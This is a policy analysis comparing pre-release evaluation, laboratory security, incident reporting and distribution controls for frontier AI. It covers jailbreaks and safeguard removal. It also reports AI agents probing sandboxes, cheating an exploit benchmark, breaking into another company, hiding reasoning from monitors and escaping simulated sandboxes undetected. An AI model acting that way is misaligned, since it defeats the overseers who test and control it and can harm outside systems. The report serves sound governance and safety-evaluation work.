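# Policy instruments for frontier AI risk: pre-release evaluation, laboratory security, incident reporting and distribution controls compared

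## The four instruments and the risks they act on

Governments have four main policy instruments for reducing the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before its developer makes it available. Laboratory security means helping developers prevent theft of a model and keep it inside its test environment during development. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority or the public about harms, breaches and near misses. Distribution control means any rule or order limiting who may obtain or use a model. All four draw on limited public money, legal authority and technical expertise.

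### Weights, access and safeguards

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network performs well on a vast body of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments that more than a hundred experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.

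Developers offer access to their models in two main ways. Users of a hosted model send requests to the provider's servers through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can monitor requests, fix a fault for everyone at once and close accounts. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that anyone can download, run and modify. They are often called open source, though most developers keep the training data and code private. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. Publishing weights is irreversible, because even if hosting sites delete their copies, which deters casual users, Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still get the model from wherever somebody has stored or reposted it.

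Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for example by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Once weights are public, the provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply, because they ran on the provider's machines. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo these refusals. They rate filtering hazardous material out of the training data as more durable, because the model then has no hazardous knowledge to reactivate.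 Even then, a user can supply the missing information along with the request.

A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without breaking into the laboratory's systems or obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model acquires some of the original's abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

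### The risks and the actors

A United Nations panel of 40 scientists concluded in July 2026 that no one can currently guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). Four more specific risks matter for choosing between the instruments.

Of these risks, cyberattack has the most evidence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises the main finding of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The hackers' system compares widely used software before and after each security patch, infers the flaw that the patch closed, writes an attack and launches it with no human involved. It used both frontier models and locally hosted ones, so a rule covering only one kind of release might have affected only part of the system. *AI Hacking Incidents*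 (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 with stated or suspected AI use, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. The AI assisted a human in 197 of the 289 attacks and ran on its own in 25. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from closer attention to such attacks.

Biological misuse is much less documented but could do far more damage. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to tell to what extent material obstacles still hold novices back.

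A third risk is that a model may act against its instructions, even without a malicious user. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a true loss of control, though it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

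A rival state could also steal a frontier model's weights, and would then be free to remove the model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. TechRadar reported that the White House accused China in July 2026 of stealing from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

How much an instrument achieves against any of these depends on who is trying to get the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A sophisticated adversary is a state agency or well-funded group that can get an adequate substitute for the withheld capability. It may steal a model, train its own, distil a hosted one, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign release. What counts as adequate depends on the task. A model can be an adequate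 substitute for finding software flaws but still be unable to carry out an intrusion unaided. An opportunistic misuser would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Restrictions can also delay defenders, such as software maintainers and network security staff, who often have too few resources to pursue a substitute.

Tse and colleagues divide users by what they can do with a model's weights, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks up to actors with the expertise and computing power of a developer. The levels are connected because one professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and repost it, after which ordinary users need no special skill to use it without them.

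*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release policy, models a laboratory that weighs its own losses from delaying release against the welfare of defenders. The laboratory can therefore choose to give defenders a shorter head start than would be best for society.

### From training to harm

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. The first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Somebody can steal the model's weights as soon as they exist, so laboratory security has to be in place before anyone knows what the model can do. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this security from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can stop from stealing the weights.

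Next the laboratory refines the model and its staff start using it, often as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by operating tools such as a web browser with little supervision. Outsiders know little about this stage. Laboratory security now includes containment, which means that engineers limit the model's access to the internet and to other computers so that it cannot reach far if it acts against instructions. If the model escapes these limits and someone catches it before it does harm, the near miss can already be reported as an incident, but a company with no duty to report can keep it to itself.

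Pre-release evaluation can begin long before the public gets access to a model. Testers measure how well the model finds and exploits security flaws, and how easily a jailbreak defeats its safeguards. For an open-weight release, they also need to retrain the model for harm, as an attacker would, because ordinary tests show only the minimum of what someone could do with the weights. Testers can also miss uses that nobody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

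Distribution controls apply when a model is released. A government might leave the model open to all customers, require identity checks, bar users in certain countries or forbid publication of the weights. It might also call for defender-first access, in which selected defenders get the model before wider release.

An opportunistic misuser might obtain the model and use it to break into a hospital's network. If the model is hosted, the provider may notice the pattern of use and close the account. If it is open-weight, the developer can't see how it is used, and the attack is discovered only after it has done damage. A prompt incident report lets other hospitals close the same gap and gives evaluators something new to test for. A thief can misuse weights stolen from the laboratory directly, and neither a release test nor a licence would prevent it.

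| Instrument | What it acts on | Who carries it out | Can its effect be undone? | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Knowledge of a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Developers, government institutes, outside testers | Testers can repeat or correct a test; nobody can recall an open-weight release that relied on it | Abilities that testers fail to draw out; models whose developers refuse testing; what a thief does with a stolen copy |
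| Laboratory security | Access to weights; actions of models under development | Developers, with government help such as threat intelligence | Developers can tighten or relax it at any time; a theft is permanent | Weights that a developer publishes on purpose; distillation through ordinary access; misuse by customers |
| Incident reporting | Knowledge of harms, breaches and near misses | Developers, victims and the authority that receives reports | Authorities can correct a report; attack details, once public, stay public | The first harm of its kind; events that nobody notices or that a company hides |
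| Distribution control | Who may obtain or use a model | Governments, developers, hosting platforms | For hosted models, yes, in both directions; for open weights, a government can lift a ban but cannot recall copies | Copies already downloaded; substitutes from abroad; a model's conduct inside the laboratory |

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of assessment built around this idea. In one of its examples, an open-weight model answers a question about a dangerous pathogen. If the same facts are on Wikipedia, the release adds almost no risk, even if the answer looks alarming. If the model explains a step that no existing source or model explains, the marginal risk comes from that extra help.

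OpenAI tried to measure this quantity before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, then compared it with other models. The trained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have marginally increased biological capability. The results contributed to the decision to release the models, though OpenAI both assessed the risk and had an interest in the release.

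Estimates of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automated discovery of software flaws as low, in part because they knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with one. That reason is hard to rely on now, given the campaign that Google described in November 2026. Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises a risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%, even though each release looks minor.

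### Capacity or restriction

One policy dispute is whether scarce public money and authority should go to evaluation, security and reporting, or to limiting distribution. It became concrete in the United States in mid-2026. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive suspending foreign access to frontier models. *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) asked Australia's government to contest the directive. In July, leading industry figures spoke out against a potential ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026).

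That month 25 organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that modified versions of released weights are difficult to trace or reverse, but asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or models and would gain from these policies. The signatories did not ask for spending on laboratory security or incident reporting, so the letter supports only part of the case for building capacity.

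The two policies overlap in practice. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to test its GLM-5.3 model, then broadened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release. The restrictions gave the testers time, and their work helped determine when the restrictions could end. The instruments depend on one another in other ways too. A test changes little if nobody has the power to delay a release, tests are needed to decide which models a licensing rule should cover, and a ban on publishing weights fails if the laboratory cannot prevent their theft.

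Governments still have to choose which instrument to fund next and which to back with new legal powers. A specialist who spends the year deciding export licences cannot also test models. An agency that relies on developers to submit their models and report their failures may learn less from them if it also uses those disclosures to block their products.

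## Pre-release evaluation: how a test leads to a release decision

The findings of a pre-release evaluation depend first on what the developer lets testers do with the model. The developer's own staff can examine it as they like, but government institutes and independent evaluators get what the developer agrees to give them. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), these outside testers often have limited access, limited information and little time.

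### Access

Outside testers often have only black-box access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can inspect everything inside the network and retrain it. Testers without early access must wait for the public product, where the provider's filters hide what the model could do without them and request limits may leave too few results for a firm measurement.

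Black-box testers can learn much more if the developer switches off the filters and supplies a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Testers who also know what the developer's own tests found, and how its safeguards work, can look for gaps instead of repeating the developer's work. Testers get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The British government's institute and the independent evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

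Developers have reasons to be careful with outside testers. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, document rooms on the company's premises and interfaces that let testers study a model without holding its weights. Some of the more ambitious technical methods are still too slow or cumbersome for regular use on large models.

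### Turning a threat into tasks

Testers can't directly test a worry such as "criminals could use this model to break into a hospital", so they first divide it into steps, such as finding an exposed machine, writing code that exploits it and moving from there to the patient records. They then set tasks for each step and decide in advance what counts as success. Thinking of the threats is the hard part. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools attached and the systems around them.

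In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it built with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. DualChem's questions are realistic, with answers that could serve a good or a bad purpose, so they are closer to what a careful misuser would ask than the openly harmful requests on which earlier chemistry tests concentrated.

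Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The scores measure knowledge, which is only part of the danger. Officials want to know about uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Evaluators can measure it directly by giving novices the same task with and without the model and comparing the results, but this takes far longer than running a list of questions. American guidance on the method is still in draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Even for automated question tests, which are simpler, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

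The questions also have to stay secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test and score well without having the general ability. He recommended that governments have their own tests. His company sells such tests, but the point about secrecy holds regardless and is one reason for a government to classify its tests.

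### Drawing out ability and attacking safeguards

A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have refused, misread the instructions or needed a tool that the testers did not provide. Elicitation means ruling out these other explanations so that the result reflects the model's full ability. Testers rewrite the prompts, attach tools such as a code editor and read the model's reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a real limit. If they have white-box access, they can retrain the model for the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

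Testers also need to repeat the task, because an attacker can. Suppose a model succeeds at an intrusion in 5% of independent attempts. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. A tester who runs it 30 times has a 21% chance of seeing only failures, and might report that the model cannot do it. More time and a higher limit on requests reduce this kind of error by allowing testers to make more attempts.

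Testers measure the safeguards separately. They put the refusals and filters back in place, try to jailbreak the model and record how much skill and effort it takes. Knowing how the filters work lets them test more rigorously, but that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. DualChem found that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reports that they found no such pattern.

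For a hosted model, the tests of ability and of safeguards both matter. If the model is very capable but its safeguards hold up, its developer might reasonably release it and monitor how people use it. For an open-weight model, the test of ability matters far more because users can remove the safeguards.

### Setting the result against a threshold

In the standard risk management sequence that Ziosi and colleagues set out, an organisation decides at the planning stage what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies and analyses the risks and compares the findings with that level. The order matters because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing its test results can always choose one that its model passes.

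A threshold may concern ability alone, such as completing a simulated intrusion without human help, or marginal risk. The consequences of crossing it vary even more. A developer's own policy might call for stronger safeguards and a second round of tests, or for release to defenders first. A law might forbid release. Under the current American order, the government would like to examine a model that crosses the threshold before others get it.

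### The United States: a classified test and a voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers only one danger, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define the term, and the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

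The same section called for a voluntary framework in which a developer asks the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, a form of defender-first access. The order sets no minimum for how long the partners should have the model before everyone else.

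The length of the government's access period was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. A developer that granted the full 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, would be at the generous end of the range that Charnock and colleagues found, but it could grant less.

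The order gives the NSA no power to stop a release, even if the agency finds that the model is alarmingly good at hacking. Section 3 expressly bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government can still apply pressure by other means, as it did with the export directive of 12 June. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, the test can constrain a release only because the government can restrict distribution, and developers have to guess which results would lead it to do so.

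The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date companies would start using them (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the text (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). An official said only that talks on the next steps were under way (quoted in Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

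In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, listed ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The programme is hard to judge because its secrecy prevents outsiders from checking for these gaps. The briefing also warned that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

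MacCarthy writes that the review "apparently" leaves out open-weight models, which he attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Whether the government should review such models is part of the wider dispute over downloadable models. But leaving them out limits the value of the test, because a mistaken clean result does the most damage when a release can't be reversed, as with open weights.

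#### The changed role of CAISI

Until 2026 the main American tester was the civilian centre at NIST that helped build DualChem. It began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the autumn of 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed NIST to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require publication of the results.

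The order moved the most sensitive work, the classified cyber test, away from NIST and gave the NSA the central role. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, is one of the officials to be consulted, and BGR reports that even this role was an addition to the May draft. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains that the center still leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes voluntary agreements with developers. Evaluations for biological and chemical weapons risks are therefore outside the 30-day review and depend on these separate agreements.

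CAISI also studies foreign models, including possible hidden behaviour planted by their makers. It evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it on 16 June. These tests can warn buyers and help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the release. The centre's findings may have more practical effect through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST intends the agreement to support evaluation at the point of purchase, when the government can choose another product.

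The centre's remit also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Those governments may therefore be harder to convince that its assessments of American and Chinese models are impartial.

#### Auditors

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord setting these deadlines is nonbinding. The auditors could bring testers' findings to company boards. But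 a developer that hires its own auditor can usually replace it, so the value of this further check depends heavily on what the auditors may see and whom they may tell.

### Britain's institute and the American request to test first

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. Developers decide whether to submit their models, and most of the leading developers are American. In late September 2026 the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release.

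Officials gave two reasons. One was that the United States should review the models first "because they're American companies", as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The other was security. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the government wanted to make sure American systems were safe before developers shared the models with partners. The second reason has some logic, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and each additional organisation with early access is another place from which the model could leak.

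The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the reversal, with no immediate comment from the companies or the president's representatives.

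The interruption lasted little more than two weeks, but it came from a request with no stated legal force. Even if Britain builds the best testing institute in the world, it can lose access to the models whenever the American government asks for that access to be cut off. The institute's results also matter to Americans, because a second team with different methods can catch what the first missed.

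### Evaluation duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable and widely used ones, to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers run the tests themselves or arrange for others to do so. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, a power that the American order does not grant and Britain's institute does not have.

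The details are in a code of practice that developers may sign to show how they comply. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not explain what each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose that best practice would mean black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The state of the art would mean grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. The innovative option would mean white-box access with comprehensive information, for a sudden large advance or when the release depends on the result.

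This is the researchers' proposal and does not bind the Commission. Under the loosest reading, a developer could meet its duty with a test that the researchers consider too shallow for high-confidence results.

### One agency as author and judge of the standard

The main institutional criticism of the American framework concerns the power of the NSA's director. Three departments develop the benchmarks together, but the director makes the final decision on the threshold and on which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. If the benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack, every model will appear safer than it is, and the agency applying the benchmark will have no particular reason to notice. The order also has no public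 criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital group or bank that does not get early access cannot tell why.

Under the proposed remedy, the Department of Defense would name federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

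The plan protects the test by keeping the questions secret, while still letting someone else check them. It requires extra time and staff, and time is scarce in a 30-day review. The assessors would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which already has contracts with these centres and would select them. The centres could probably correct a technical error, but it is less certain that they would challenge a threshold the department preferred for its own reasons.

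### What a test is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing any model brings a benefit of 2, that releasing a dangerous one also does harm of 100, and that 5% of models are dangerous. Releasing a model without a test is then worth 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3 on average, while withholding it is worth 0. Someone who knows nothing more about a particular model will therefore withhold it, even though 95% of models are safe.

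The next case adds a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test catches 40 of them and misses 10, and it clears 855 of the 950 safe models. Releasing the 865 models with a clean result brings a benefit of 1,730 and harm of 1,000, for a net gain of 730, or 0.73 per model tested.

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, 25 of them get through. Releasing every model that passes then brings a benefit of 1,760 and a harm of 2,500, a net loss of 0.74 per model tested. It is still better to withhold every model whatever the test shows, so the test doesn't affect the decision and has no value. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 65% of dangerous models before it has any value.

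| Rule, applied to 1,000 models | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all without testing | 50 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Withhold all | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Release if a 50% test is clean | 25 | 95 | −0.74 |
| Release if an 80% test is clean | 10 | 95 | 0.73 |
| Release if two independent 50% tests are both clean | 12.5 | 180.5 | 0.31 |

The last row is relevant to the dispute over British testing and to the proposal for outside assessors. Two tests that are each worthless alone can be useful together, because a dangerous model has to pass both. This works only if the testers make different mistakes. Two teams that use the same questions and elicitation methods will tend to miss the same models, so the second team adds little except false alarms.

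The example also assumes that the decision-maker bears the harm and would withhold a model when in doubt. A developer earns much of the benefit while the harm falls mostly on others, so it may release the model anyway. Even the 50% test would then be useful, because it would raise the average from −3 to −0.74 if somebody could hold back the models it flagged. If nobody can, even a perfect test leaves the average at −3, unless its findings lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards or give defenders time to repair their systems.

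## What evaluations have caught, missed and caused

In several documented cases, developers have repaired safeguards after outside tests. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. CAISI, the American testing centre at NIST, had early access and kept testing the product after release. Its staff found two security flaws that would have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack worked about half the time. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that it fixed both flaws within one business day.

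Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked a different set of safeguards, meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, along with helpful-only models. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, enforcement changes and further training of its filters. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, to remove the underlying weakness. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

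The institute has also measured how much work it takes to defeat safeguards. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Finding one took about 10 minutes in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work would deter most opportunistic misusers, unless an expert published the jailbreak, but a state agency could easily put in that much time. The comparison also can't show how much of the increase came from outside testing and how much from the developer's own work on the later model.

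In all these cases the developers fixed the product and carried on. Outside findings seem to lead to repairs more readily than to delays, probably because a repair costs a developer much less. OpenAI did stop all training and use of one research model on 25 July 2026, but only after the model's agents had broken into another company during a test.

### Biological trials with novices

A model may contain a lot of dangerous biological knowledge and still be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in the summer of 2025 and published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered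 their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the whole sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that only a very large effect would have shown up in this measure. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the tasks were pooled, the estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models modestly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

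Novices gained much more from models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

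A developer that relies on question tests alone may therefore overestimate what a beginner can do in the laboratory. But the Active Site result is weak grounds for relaxing a threshold in late 2026, because it concerns models from mid-2025 and much more capable ones have come out since. Such a trial is also too slow for the government's review under the American order, which lasts at most 30 days. This one took a summer to run, and its results appeared the following February. Officials will have to base release decisions on quick tests, and can use slower trials to find out how well those tests predict what people manage to do.

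### Results that mislead

A tester who gives a model too little time can underestimate how likely it is to misbehave. OpenAI found this in its July 2026 cyber evaluations, which used a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the longer an agent could reason about a task, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

Cheating can inflate scores. An investigation by the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that agents worked out a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An agent that cheats its way to a high score may be a capable hacker, but its score no longer measures the skill being tested. ExploitGym's 898 tasks also included 198 that no model had ever solved. Some may be impossible,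 and failing those would reveal nothing about a model's limits.

A model that recognises a test might also hold back on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 before release in 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically. The same review caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist on whether the results could be misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

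That approach depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and they increasingly don't need to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AISI on 2 December 2026, draws on the institute's pre-release testing and reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

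*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a researcher tells them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

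In another experiment, the researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网科技 also reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently when watched. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2025, unless testers find other ways to check the result.

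### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

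Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible because they included estimates of progress in algorithms. On the published benchmark index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Readers have to trust METR's judgement in settling on 2.

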